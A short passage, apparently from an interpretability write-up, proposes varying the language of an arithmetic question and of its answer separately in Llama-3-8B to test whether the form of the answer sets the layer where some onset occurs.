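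Changing the form of the question and the form of the answer separately would show which one determines the onset. Llama-3-8B could answer "cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós" in digits and "44 + 22" in Spanish. If the onset stayed at layer 19 in the first case and moved in the second, it would depend mainly on the form of the answer.
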